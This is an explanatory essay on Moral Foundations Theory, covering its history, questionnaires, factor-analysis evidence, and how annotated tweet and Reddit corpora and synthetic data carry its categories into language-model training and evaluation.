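# How datasets, synthetic data and model evaluations can make a moral taxonomy look like discovered structure

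## What are moral foundations, and what would it mean to reify them?

Moral Foundations Theory (MFT), a theory in social psychology, holds that moral judgment rests on a few innate concerns, which each culture develops in its own way. The usual list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists built questionnaires and stock scenarios around this list, and computer scientists later used it to label texts and to train and test language models. Such a list is a moral taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for sorting moral concerns. Researchers still dispute whether human judgments divide along these lines.

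One stock scenario describes a coach who celebrates with the opposing team's players just after they have won. The psychologists who wrote it classified it under loyalty, and kept it after 76% of the people who rated it picked betrayal of a group as the main reason it was wrong (another 17% thought it wasn't wrong at all). A programmer can then use the sentence and its label as a training example for software meant to recognise loyalty in text. A language model can also use the sentence as a template to write similar ones, such as one about a choir director who applauds a rival choir. The new sentence is labelled "loyalty" from the start because the prompt named that category. Finally, a model answers a questionnaire that includes some loyalty items and gets a loyalty score. Every step uses the list of foundations, but none requires anyone to ask whether loyalty is a separate thing in human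 moral psychology.

Much of this can happen inside a single study. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini imitate the scenarios until each category held about 200 of them (216 for loyalty), and human experts reviewed the results. From the enlarged set they computed a "concept direction" for each foundation in 14 language models, a line in a model's internal activation space that separates one category's examples from the others. They checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same foundations. Then they shifted the models' activations along each direction and measured the effect with MFT's own questionnaire. The study wasn't entirely circular, since they also used a values questionnaire from a different theory and a question about political ideology.

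### Where the list came from

Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern psychology of moral development, thought morality was ultimately one thing, justice. Carol Gilligan answered that morality also included care, which could not be derived from justice. The anthropologist Richard Shweder, after research in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, argued for three moral languages: an ethic of autonomy, concerned with harm, rights and justice; an ethic of community, concerned with duty, respect and loyalty; and an ethic of divinity, concerned with purity, sanctity and sin. According to *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013), Jonathan Haidt had worked with Shweder and with Alan Fiske, who had a scheme of four basic social relationships. Haidt wanted to unify the two schemes, but they did not merge neatly.

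Haidt and Joseph (2004) drew up the first list of moral foundations in *Intuitive ethics* by comparing five works by other scholars: two on human universals, two on cultural variation and one on the roots of morality in other primates. They listed the kinds of social situation that each work described people (or chimpanzees) as approving or disapproving of, and counted how many of the five works mentioned each kind. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity because of research into disgust and into the many moral rules about food, sex and corpses. Such a tally is a sensible way to find candidate foundations, but it is weak evidence about how the mind is divided, because it counts what scholars chose to write about.

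The original list had four entries, and loyalty was not among them. Haidt and Joseph treated loyalty as a virtue that could develop from reciprocity, as with loyalty to friends, or from hierarchy, as with loyalty to chiefs and generals. In a footnote, they suggested an "ingroup" module as the best candidate for a fifth entry. In *When morality opposes justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007), "ingroup/loyalty" had become a foundation. The 2013 chapter nonetheless credits the 2004 article with all five. This is probably just abbreviation, but it makes the list look more settled at the outset than it was, particularly for loyalty, the category that now includes the coach.

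Graham and colleagues sum the theory up in four claims, and say that psychologists would have to abandon it if any one of them failed:

- There is a "first draft" of the moral mind, which they describe as "organized in advance of experience".
- Cultural learning edits that draft as a child grows up.
- Moral judgments are mostly quick intuitions, and reasoning comes afterwards.
- There are several foundations, because our ancestors faced several recurring social problems.

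Moral foundations theorists' favourite comparison is with taste. The world's cuisines differ widely, but all have to taste good to people with the same handful of taste receptors. The table lists each foundation with the ancestral problem that Graham and colleagues assign to it and a violation adapted from the stock scenarios.

| Foundation | Ancestral problem | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
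| Care | Protecting and caring for children | A girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play |
| Fairness | Reaping the benefits of two-way partnerships | A runner takes a shortcut to win a marathon |
| Loyalty | Forming coalitions that hold together | A coach celebrates with the winning opponents |
| Authority | Forging useful relationships within a hierarchy | A girl keeps interrupting her teacher |
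| Sanctity | Avoiding communicable disease | A teenager urinates in a crowded wave pool |

According to MFT, each foundation responds to far more than the problem that produced it. Care, on this account, began as a response to the distress of one's own child and now also responds to baby seals and cartoon characters. MFT also groups care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" ones.

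### How many foundations there are

The list has kept changing. In 2012 Haidt proposed a sixth foundation, liberty, which covers objections to domination and coercion, as when a man tells his girlfriend that she must convert to his religion. The 2023 revision of the theory's main questionnaire also has six categories, but it leaves out liberty and splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Equality concerns equal treatment and equal shares, while proportionality concerns rewards that match what each person put in. Giving everyone on a group project the same grade, including a student who did nothing, satisfies equality but not proportionality.

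MFT's proponents openly say that they do not know how many foundations there are. Graham and colleagues write that there are perhaps 74, perhaps 122 or 27, "or maybe only 5". In 2007 they offered a thousand dollars to anyone who could demonstrate a further foundation, or show that two of the five should be merged or one dropped. They later reported in *Moral Foundations Theory* that nobody won the full prize in the two years it was on offer, though three entrants received $500 each for strong candidates. Other candidates include honesty, ownership and a form of honour important in the Middle East, which Jesse Graham studied with Mohammad Atari.

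That openness is hard to carry over into a dataset. A labelled dataset needs a definite set of labels, so whoever builds one has to pick a version of the theory and stay with it. In a small example of this, Yu and colleagues had scenarios covering five foundations, but the revised questionnaire has six scales, so they averaged equality and proportionality back into one fairness score. This was reasonable, and other researchers had done it before, but it meant that the results could not show a distinction MFT's revisers had thought important enough to build into their test.

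### The instruments

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has two halves of 15 items each. In one half, people rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide what is right or wrong, such as whether someone betrayed their group. In the other, they agree or disagree with statements such as "chastity is an important and valuable virtue". Each foundation's score is the average of the answers to its items. The 2023 revision, the MFQ-2, has 36 items, six for each of its six categories.

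Both questionnaires ask mainly about principles. Someone may rate loyalty as highly relevant to morality and still see little wrong with what the coach did. The Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV) are meant to get closer to actual judgments. People read about 130 one-sentence scenes, all beginning with "You see", and rate how wrong the behaviour is. Some scenes, included for comparison, show behaviour that breaks only a social convention, such as drinking a whole cup of coffee with a stirring spoon.

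How the vignettes were chosen affects everything built on them. The writers tried to keep each scene free of any other foundation's concerns. For instance, the care scenes mostly involve strangers, to keep loyalty out. About 30 people then saw each scene and picked the main reason it was wrong from a menu with one entry per foundation (including liberty) and one for "not morally wrong". The writers kept a scene only if at least 60% picked the intended foundation and no other single foundation drew 20% or more. This is good practice for experiments that need clean examples of each category, but it removes scenes that people found equally disloyal and unfair. The menu also gave people no way to say that an act was wrong for a reason not listed. If the remaining vignettes separate neatly into foundations, that is partly because of how they were filtered.

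The crudest instrument is the word list. The Moral Foundations Dictionary and its second edition list words for each foundation, and software counts how often they occur in a text. A simple count can't distinguish a speech about betrayal from an advertisement for a loyalty card, which is one reason researchers moved on to texts that people had read and labelled.

### How a language model meets the categories

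A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. In pretraining, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Developers then train the resulting base model on smaller, more carefully chosen material, such as good answers to instructions, so that it behaves like an assistant. This stage is called post-training, and fine-tuning is the general term for such further training. For instance, a researcher can fine-tune a model on foundation-labelled data until it answers "loyalty" when given the sentence about the coach. In an evaluation, the researcher asks the model fixed questions and scores the answers without changing the model.

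MFT can enter at any of these stages. Articles about the theory and copies of its questionnaires are on the web, so they are very likely in the pretraining text. Fine-tuning can add labelled examples, some of which may be synthetic data, written or labelled by a model instead of a person. An evaluation can consist of the MFQ itself. A model that handles the five categories well may therefore have learned them from ordinary moral talk or from texts that already use MFT's vocabulary, and the score alone won't show which.

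### Reification, and three claims that are easy to run together

To reify a category is to treat it as something that exists independently of the description or measurement it was made for. For example, people grouped the seven stars of the Plough, or Big Dipper, because of how they look from Earth, and the grouping is useful for finding north whether or not the stars are physically related. Only five of the seven move through space together. Astronomers learned this by measuring the stars' motions, and couldn't have learned it by getting better at spotting the Plough.

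The modest claim about moral foundations is that the categories are useful, which Graham and colleagues call "pragmatic validity". As evidence, they report that across 12 world regions, liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives did, and conservatives put more on loyalty, authority and sanctity. This is a real regularity, and the foundations helped people find it. But because conservatives put more weight on all three of loyalty, authority and sanctity, a scheme that combined them into one category would have shown much the same political pattern.

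A stronger claim is that people's judgments cluster by foundation. If they do, someone who is hard on the coach should also be hard on a mayor who praises the neighbouring town, and more so than their general strictness would predict. Researchers usually test this with factor analysis, a statistical method for estimating how many underlying dimensions explain the correlations among test answers. Psychologists have long disputed whether it finds five, six or some other number.

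The strongest claim is about what minds contain. Haidt, on a personal web page, calls the foundations "five innate psychological systems". The 2013 chapter makes a more careful claim, which is easier to believe but harder to check. It describes each foundation as a set of related mental modules, meaning small specialised mechanisms that evolution shaped for one kind of problem, but says a reader can accept MFT without accepting modules, so long as they accept the innate first draft. Graham and colleagues write that foundations "are not spots in the brain". They reject the demand that they name genes or neural circuits, but accept studies of infants and children as a crucial test.

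Clusters in people's answers would not by themselves show that the foundations exist. Judgments about coaches and mayors might go together because the same households, churches and parties teach both, because the test items resemble one another, or because people have learned the theory's categories and begun to judge by them (the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping" effect). MFT also requires a foundation to appear in many cultures and have an evolutionary explanation, as Levine points out in the blog post *Jonathan Haidt's six foundations of morality*. Nor would a country where the answers didn't form five clusters by itself show that the foundations were missing, because the theory holds that cultures build very different moralities on the same foundations.

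Results from language models are a further step removed from human psychology because they describe models. Yu and colleagues conclude that the separate directions they found lend "computational support for pluralist theories of morality". They may, if the models absorbed those divisions from the way people ordinarily talk. But a model can also learn to tell loyalty scenes from care scenes because the examples differ consistently and somebody labelled them, just as it can learn to tell scenes on buses from scenes in kitchens. Success at either task doesn't by itself show that the human mind has a separate module for each category.

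## Do human answers divide into five or six foundations?

People's answers to moral questionnaires fall into groups that match the foundations only roughly. Models with five factors usually fit the answers better than models with one, two or three, but they usually still miss psychologists' standard for a good fit. The fit is better for the MFQ-2, in part because its items were selected for behaving as the theory predicted.

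### How the test works

Confirmatory factor analysis starts from a guess about which hidden quantities, called factors, influence people's answers. Suppose people rate how wrong it is for a coach to celebrate with the winning opponents, for a mayor to praise the neighbouring town, for a girl to interrupt her teacher, and for an employee to ignore the boss. A researcher might guess that the first two ratings depend on how much someone cares about loyalty, and the last two on how much they care about authority. Each item has a loading, a number that measures how closely it tracks its factor. If every loading is 0.7 and the two factors correlate at 0.4, then two items on the same factor should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and two items on different factors at 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.20. Software finds the loadings and factor correlations that best reproduce the correlations in the real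 data, and the researcher checks how close the match is.

Now suppose the real correlations are 0.50 within each pair and 0.20 across pairs, except that the mayor and employee scenes also correlate at 0.50, perhaps because both involve someone's job. The two-factor model fits better than a one-factor model would, but it still fits badly because no choice of loadings can reproduce that last correlation along with the others.

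Fitting the data better than a simpler model does is also only limited evidence for the extra factors. A one-factor model is a two-factor model whose factors correlate perfectly, so letting that correlation vary can never worsen the fit. Researchers use measures that penalise the extra complexity, but with tens of thousands of respondents even a tiny improvement outweighs the penalty.

Researchers often report two measures of how well a model fits the data. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the researcher's model with a baseline model in which no two items correlate, and gives the share of the baseline's misfit that the researcher's model removes. A perfect score is 1, the usual standard for a good fit is .95, and many researchers accept .90. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the misfit that remains, adjusted for sample size and the model's complexity. Lower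 is better, and anything under about .06 counts as good.

*Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) reports model fit for the MFQ answers of 2,039 people in Britain. Misfit here is the chi-squared statistic minus the model's degrees of freedom. It was 5,148 − 404 = 4,744 for a two-factor model (individualizing and binding) and 4,752 − 395 = 4,357 for the five-factor model. The baseline model's misfit, calculated from the published CFIs, was about 15,800, so the two-factor model reduced misfit by 70% and the five-factor model by 72%. The five-factor model fit better, but both models had CFIs far below .95.

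### The original questionnaire

Graham and colleagues validated the MFQ in 2011 with 34,476 online respondents, mostly from Western countries. According to Zakharin and Bates, a model with five correlated factors fitted better than the alternatives, with a good RMSEA (.046) but a poor CFI (.824). The lecture slides *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory* quote Graham and colleagues' conclusion that the five factors gave "a good fit for participants in 11 different world areas". RMSEA can be good while CFI is poor when items correlate only weakly, because CFI measures improvement over a baseline with no correlations, and that baseline then leaves little misfit to remove. The low CFI is therefore weaker evidence against the model than it looks, but the weak correlations are still a concern, since items that measure the same foundation ought to correlate well.

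Davies, Sibley and Liu (2014) ran the first independent test in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, using a national probability sample of 3,994 people in New Zealand. The five-factor model again fit better than models with one, two or three factors, and better than a hierarchical version. Davies and colleagues called the fit reasonable, with a CFI of .829.

The 20-item short form has done worse. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, cite a test with about 8,000 respondents in 27 countries, where the five-factor model did not generalize well. The researchers who ran it suspected that the short form measures only two things, roughly harm and social order. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, had similar trouble with 1,496 students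 in Ghent. Their software could not find a five-factor solution because fairness and purity correlated too highly. It did find a solution for a three-factor model based on Shweder's three ethics, but the CFI was only .72.

The same students also took the Sacredness Scale, another MFT instrument, on which people report how much money they would want for doing things like kicking a dog hard in the head. The five-factor model reached .94 on this scale, but a single factor reached .90. When De Buck and Pauwels grouped the items by Shweder's three ethics, the groups correlated with each other at .71 to .84. Students who wanted a lot of money to violate one foundation mostly wanted a lot to violate the others.

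Harper and Rhodes gave British respondents the full MFQ and nine items about liberty. In their first sample, of 428 people, a standard check pointed to five factors, but they kept three (traditionalism, compassion and liberty) because they wanted a simple and coherent measure. The strongest items on the fourth factor, which they discarded, were about showing a lack of loyalty and betraying one's group, so that factor looks much like the loyalty foundation. In a second sample, of 322, their three-factor model had a CFI of .77, which rose to .87 after they removed badly fitting items. The five-factor model had a CFI of .73, but that model covered all 30 original items. These results are stronger evidence against the five-factor model than for the three-factor model.

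When Zakharin and Bates looked for what a well-fitting model would need, the biggest single improvement came from adding factors for the MFQ's two question formats, relevance and agreement, which are unrelated to moral content. This raised the CFI from .72 to .84, while going from two foundations to five had raised it by less than .03. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, also found a large gain from modelling the formats, across five samples with 464,229 people. They used a bifactor model, in which an item's score depends on both its foundation and its format. This also changed how strongly the foundations correlated with people's attitudes and moral decisions, so some published correlations probably partly reflect the question formats.

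Zakharin and Bates's model keeps care and fairness whole but divides the three binding foundations into five: hierarchy, purity, sanctity, loyalty to clan and loyalty to country. Purity covers disgusting and unnatural acts, while sanctity covers God's approval, chastity and separate roles for men and women. The model fitted well in three more samples and somewhat less well in a Chinese one (CFI .93). The five studies included 11,496 people in total. But the model is elaborate, with 13 factors and 232 estimated parameters for 30 questions. Adding the two extra foundations raised the CFI only from .90 to .92, and broader factors, such as one running from political left to right, improved the fit more.

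| Test of the MFQ | People | Preferred model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues, 2011 | 34,476 | Five factors | .824 | .046 |
| Davies and colleagues | 3,994 | Five factors | .829 | .063 |
| De Buck and Pauwels, short form | 1,496 | Three factors | .720 | .081 |
| Harper and Rhodes, second sample | 322 | Three factors, with some items removed | .87 | .07 |
| Zakharin and Bates, first sample | 2,039 | Seven foundations and six other factors | .964 | .032 |

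### Comparing one group with another

Researchers who compare countries or political camps also need measurement invariance, meaning that the test works the same way in each group. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of it. The MFQ item "I am proud of my country's history" illustrates the main three. With configural invariance, the item goes together with the same other items in both countries. With metric invariance, it also tracks loyalty equally closely in both. With scalar invariance, equally loyal people give the same answer on average in both countries. If schools in one country teach children to profess national pride, people there will rate the item higher than equally loyal people elsewhere, and a comparison of averages will make the country look more loyal than it is.

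The MFQ often fails at the second or third level. *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory* cites one study that found metric but not scalar invariance between Black and White Americans, and another in which the five-factor structure held in both Western and non-Western samples but the loadings differed. This isn't unusual for a psychological test. Sheppard and colleagues reviewed 233 publications on personality, including values and beliefs, and found no instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures. Harper and Rhodes also cite evidence that the problem does not change the conclusions about liberals and conservatives. A scalar failure is mainly a reason to distrust rankings of countries by average loyalty. A configural failure, like the one in the 27-country test, is worse for MFT because it means the items do not form the proposed groups, so those groups cannot be compared.

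### Choosing items for the MFQ-2

Atari, Haidt and colleagues designed the MFQ-2 to fix these problems. The supplement to their 2023 paper, *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, describes how. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They wrote 116 candidate statements, sorted by foundation from the start, and gave them to 840 people in the United States and India. They checked how well each statement correlated with the matching score on the old MFQ. They also analysed each foundation's statements separately, with the number of factors set to one, which could expose a weak statement but could not reveal that a foundation was really two things. In the next round they analysed 73 surviving statements together. Statistical checks suggested between five and seven factors, and they specified six. Later they dropped 14 statements that tracked more than one factor, leaving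 the final 36.

Removing statements that measure two things at once is ordinary, competent test design, but such statements may be typical of moral life. In the analysis of 73 statements, those about loyalty to one's family grouped more with the authority items than with the loyalty items, the strongest of which were all about one's country. In another analysis, the loyalty and authority items formed a single cluster. Removing mixed statements makes the factors more distinct than the concerns behind them may be, much as filtering the vignettes did. Some of the circularity therefore predates the use of language models.

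Atari and colleagues then tested the MFQ-2 in 19 countries. When they pooled the data and let every item load on every factor, the fit was good (CFI .958). Under the stricter model, with each item tied to its own foundation, the CFI for individual countries ranged from .79 in Argentina to .91 in the United Arab Emirates. After 21 adjustments, the average was .89, eight countries reached .90 and none reached .95. However, each country had only about 200 participants, and small samples tend to depress the CFI of a model with this many items. The RMSEA was acceptable throughout.

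Each of the 21 adjustments allows two items to correlate beyond what their common foundation explains, and nine of them connect pairs of loyalty items. We would expect this if loyalty were more than one thing. Zakharin and Bates later tested the MFQ-2 in Britain and the United States and found that loyalty split into loyalty to groups and loyalty to country.

A stricter test is planned in Germany. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) published their protocol, *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, in March 2026, before collecting any data, so it reports no results. The protocol commits them to a CFI above .95 for a good fit, at most three adjustments of the kind that Atari and colleagues made 21 times, and a comparison with a seven-factor model that divides loyalty. They will recruit about 1,200 people and repeat the analysis on a held-out half of the sample. They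 will also ask respondents whether an AI agent filled in the survey and exclude anyone who says yes.

### What factor analysis can still reveal

Choosing items to fit a theory makes the theory more likely to succeed, but it can still fail, and psychologists have learned from the failures. Fairness is the best example. In one of Atari and colleagues' samples, scores for equality and proportionality correlated at only .02. The old fairness foundation had combined these two concerns, which were unrelated at least in those people, and MFT's own proponents changed their list. Loyalty has also split repeatedly, on both versions of the questionnaire, which is a similar warning.

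When answers do divide into the expected factors, the result is harder to interpret. If a questionnaire has six statements each about trains, gardening and cheese, and leaves out any that combine topics, such as eating cheese on a train, people's answers will form three clean factors. These would be real patterns in what people like, but not three innate systems.

Factor analysis also cannot find a category that no item covers. When Harper and Rhodes added liberty items to the MFQ, a liberty factor appeared. None of the 116 candidate statements for the MFQ-2 is about lying, so they could not have produced an honesty factor, however much honesty matters to people morally.

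### Evidence from outside the questionnaire

Defenders of MFT can still appeal to its usefulness, or "pragmatic validity", and the MFQ-2 gives them a good case. Atari and colleagues found that the MFQ-2 explained an average of 37% of the variation between people across 30 other measures, compared with 30% for the original MFQ. The foundations also predicted different things. Care was the strongest predictor of empathic concern, equality of support for redistribution, and proportionality of a preference for rewarding merit. A single score for moral strictness could not capture these differences. But some of the predictive power arises because the MFQ-2 and the other measures cover similar opinions. Someone who agrees that the world would be better if everyone earned the same will tend to favour redistribution, whether or not equality is a moral foundation.

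The political pattern depends partly on the examples in the questions. Harper and Rhodes describe an experiment in which Jan Voelkel and Mark Brandt asked about loyalty to a labour union instead of one's country and found that liberals endorsed loyalty at high rates. Zakharin and Bates also cite a meta-analysis in which the correlations between foundations and political orientation were close to zero in Black samples.

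In a 2023 brain-imaging study led by Frederic Hopp, who co-wrote the German protocol, 64 people judged moral vignettes in a scanner. Regions that people use to think about other minds were more active when they judged any kind of moral violation than when they judged breaches of convention. The finer patterns of activity differed by foundation and varied with people's politics. This counts against the idea that the brain handles all wrongs identically. But scenes of disgusting behaviour and scenes of disrespect differ in many ways besides the foundation, and the study drew on the same filtered set of vignettes. The differing patterns were also spread widely across the cortex, which fits the modest version of MFT better than a version with a compact module for each foundation.

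The claim that the foundations are innate has had less support. Zakharin and Bates cite a study by Kevin Smith and colleagues that found no evidence that scores on the foundations are heritable. Haidt replied on the website for The Righteous Mind that the study had measured each foundation with two items. Measures that poor would make the foundations look unstable and unheritable even if they weren't, and the shortest MFQ that Haidt and colleagues endorse has 20 items. His reply is fair, and low heritability wouldn't rule out innateness anyway. Heritability concerns genetic differences between people, so a trait that everyone inherits alike, such as having two lungs, can have a heritability near zero. By the same reasoning, finding that the scores were heritable would not have shown that the foundations are universal.

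### Is it all harm?

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein reject the idea of separate foundations. On their account, people judge an act wrong to the extent that they see it as harmful, and the mind has a single template for wrongdoing, in which someone deliberately hurts someone vulnerable. The coach seems wrong because the players are hurt. Sexual impurity seems wrong to people who think it damages the soul, children or society. They argue that moral judgments vary between cultures and parties because people see harm in different places. In experiments, Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward found that people implicitly saw victims even in wrongs that were supposed to be harmless.

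MFT's defenders point to Haidt's earlier interviews about stories written to exclude harm, such as one in which a brother and sister sleep together once, in secret and with contraception. Many people conceded that nobody was hurt but still called it wrong. Defenders also object that if harm includes damage to a soul or a nation, the word is too broad to explain how condemning the coach differs from condemning a thief. Gray and Schein can answer that people may still see harm after they give up arguing with an interviewer. This answer seems right, and it applies to the questionnaires too. One MFQ item is the statement that people should not do disgusting things "even if no one is harmed". Someone may agree with it while still feeling that such things do harm somebody.

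Factor analysis can't show which of the two accounts is right. Finding several factors is compatible with the harm account, because people who see harm to the nation may not be the ones who see harm to the body. Finding a single general factor wouldn't prove the harm account either. Zakharin and Bates found a general factor on which every item loaded positively, but it could reflect either overall moral concern or a habit of agreeing with statements, and the MFQ has no reverse-worded items to help distinguish the two. A better test would have people rate the same acts for wrongness, harm and disloyalty, and check whether disloyalty still predicts wrongness among acts that seem equally harmful. This would require plenty of acts that are both harmful and disloyal, and the vignettes include few of them.

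## How do moral texts come to carry foundation labels?

Real tweets and comments often describe acts that are both harmful and disloyal, which the vignettes mostly leave out. Researchers train readers in MFT to label these texts, then usually simplify the labels before training a model. These steps remove much of the overlap, so a large collection of such texts is a weaker test of whether people distinguish the foundations than it might seem.

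Researchers have relied heavily on two collections. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) reported 35,108 labelled tweets, though *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found only 34,987 unique ones in the released file. The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus followed in 2022. The paper introducing it reported 16,123 comments, and people still cite that number, but Nguyen and colleagues counted 17,886 in the released version. Others who worked from the file got the same count or one fewer, so the larger figure is the right one for the data used to train models.

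### Choosing the texts

Because few tweets in a random sample would express a moral view, Hoover and colleagues chose seven topics they expected to provoke moral language, including Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. Within each topic, they used software to score every tweet for its similarity to ten sets of words, two for each foundation, with one for its virtue and one for its vice (loyalty and betrayal, for example). They picked the 500 top-scoring tweets for each set, and 500 more with scores near zero.

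This is a sensible way to get enough examples of every category, but roughly ten in eleven of the tweets were selected because their wording resembled MFT's. A concern with no word set of its own, such as privacy, could enter the corpus only by sharing vocabulary with a foundation or by being among the last 500. The corpus therefore can't show how much of people's moral talk the five foundations cover.

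Examples of sanctity are especially hard to find. To get more of them for *Identifying Morality Frames in Political Tweets using Relational Learning* (2021), researchers searched about 93,000 unlabelled tweets for words in the Moral Foundations Dictionary. They read all 619 matches and kept 44.

### Training the annotators

Hoover and colleagues report that 13 undergraduates at the University of Southern California labelled the tweets after repeated training in the theory, with at least three students labelling each tweet. Ten of the 13 were liberals. On the MFQ's scale from 0 to 5, the students averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for sanctity, so the people deciding which tweets expressed sanctity cared little about it themselves. Hoover and colleagues collected these scores after the labelling and published them so that others could study the effect of the annotators' own values on their labels.

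Under the coding guide, an annotator first decides whether a tweet has moral content and labels it "nonmoral" if it has none. Otherwise, the annotator picks the foundation that seems closest and then adds any others that apply. The guide has no label for moral concerns outside the listed foundations. It gives anchor words for each category, such as "protect" under care, "family" under loyalty, and "honesty" under fairness. Annotators can therefore record lying, which no MFQ-2 item covers, but the guide steers them towards labelling it as cheating, the vice opposed to fairness.

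The Reddit annotators had more choice, since they could label equality and proportionality separately and could choose "thin morality" for a comment that was moral but didn't clearly fit any foundation. Annotators of a third collection, made from news articles, had less choice because researchers assigned each of them one foundation per article and asked them to highlight every passage that reflected it. An annotator assigned loyalty could highlight nothing, but couldn't report that a passage was about unfairness instead.

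### One comment, three annotators

Suppose someone writes on Reddit, "My friend lied to her boss to protect her brother, and I'd have done the same." One annotator labels the comment care and loyalty, because the friend protected a family member. Another labels it only loyalty. A third chooses fairness, because the friend was dishonest.

Most classifiers need a single answer for each foundation, so researchers combine the annotators' choices. Nguyen and colleagues count a foundation as present if any annotator chose it, which gives the comment three labels: care, fairness and loyalty. They reason that annotators are more likely to miss a foundation than to imagine one, and that a majority rule would leave too little data. Hoover and colleagues use a majority rule, which leaves only loyalty, so no label reflects the lie. A stricter filter keeps a text only if every annotator gave it the same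 single label, so it removes the comment. Whichever rule is used, the dataset doesn't record that honesty and loyalty conflict here, or which of them the writer put first.

The choice of rule greatly changes the data. Under the any-annotator rule, 22% of the tweets count as expressing sanctity, compared with no more than about 9% in Hoover and colleagues' majority counts. They counted ties as majorities, so two annotators out of four were enough. Among the election tweets, 61% of the majority labels that came from an even number of annotators were ties.

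Researchers then often merge categories. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) combines equality and proportionality back into fairness and counts thin morality as no foundation, as Nguyen and colleagues did a year earlier. This makes the Reddit labels match the Twitter ones. But if all three annotators had labelled the comment about the friend thin morality, it would have become a negative example for every foundation, like a comment about the weather. The merged training data therefore lacks the only label annotators could use to mark a comment as moral but outside the listed foundations.

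### How far annotators agree

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, used a measure called PABAK to calculate agreement between annotators for all three collections. For a yes-or-no label, PABAK is twice the share of texts on which two annotators agree, minus one. A score of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree half the time.

| Foundation | Reddit | Twitter | News |
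|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Loyalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Care | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

The Reddit figure for sanctity is high partly because PABAK tends to be high for rare labels. If two annotators each applied the sanctity label to 5% of comments at random, they would still agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them, nearly always that sanctity was absent, which gives a PABAK of 0.81. Ordinary kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and across the seven Twitter topics Hoover and colleagues found kappas of only .10 to .28 for the virtue of purity, their name for sanctity. Kappa, however, tends to be too low when a label is rare. Annotators also often disagreed about whether a text expressed any foundation at all, with a PABAK of 0.34 on Twitter and 0.38 on Reddit.

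This disagreement comes partly from consistent differences between annotators, so whether a tweet is labelled as sanctity depends partly on who reads it. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) trained one model to predict the Twitter labels from the text alone, and another that was also given the annotator's identity. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Adding the annotator's identity raised the average score from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100, with the largest gains for sanctity (16.6 points) and authority (14). Some of the gain may come from topic, because different groups of annotators worked on different sets of tweets. But individual annotators also had steady habits, such as a reluctance to use moral labels.

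### Removing the disagreement

Many researchers treat disagreement as noise. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) tests two ways of removing it. The first removes texts with high entropy, a measure of how widely a text's labels are spread, which is zero when everyone picks the same label. The comment about the friend received two loyalty labels, one care label and one fairness label, so its entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The maximum for three different labels is about 1.58, so the comment would be an early candidate for removal. The second method removes individual labels instead of whole texts. If the comment reads more like other loyalty comments than like other fairness comments, this method removes its fairness label.

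One of Mokhberian and colleagues' own examples shows what an entropy filter can discard. A tweet reported that police beat Freddie Gray, who was unarmed, that he needed spinal surgery afterward, and that he had died. Harm, cheating, betrayal and nonmoral each received two votes from annotators, while authority and subversion received one each. The researchers write that the tweet "organically contains different dimensions of morality". That seems right, and it is a reason to keep the tweet when studying how moral concerns combine.

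Removing high-entropy texts improved classification on the Twitter data, helped a little on Reddit and did not help on news. Removing ill-fitting labels helped on all three. Mokhberian and colleagues compared this with removing the same amount of data at random, so the gains don't come simply from having less data. However, they split the data into training and test sets after cleaning it, so the test set had also lost its hardest cases, and some of the improvement may come from the easier test.

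This resembles the filtering of the vignettes, except that the psychologists who made the vignettes openly set out to collect pure examples. Some newer data can't show disagreement between annotators. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a collection of tweets in four languages, used only one annotator each for Persian, Italian and English. These annotators were trained with an adapted version of the same MFT coding guide.

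### Labels from word lists

A cheaper method is to label texts with a dictionary. Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt compiled the original Moral Foundations Dictionary by hand, and it covers about 590 words. For the second edition, researchers started with typical words for each foundation, used software to find words that occur in similar contexts, and checked the results by hand, ending with 2,104 words. The extended dictionary has 3,270 words, whose weights come from the news annotations. For example, "suffer" has a care weight of 0.32 because annotators looking for care highlighted it 32% of the time they saw it.

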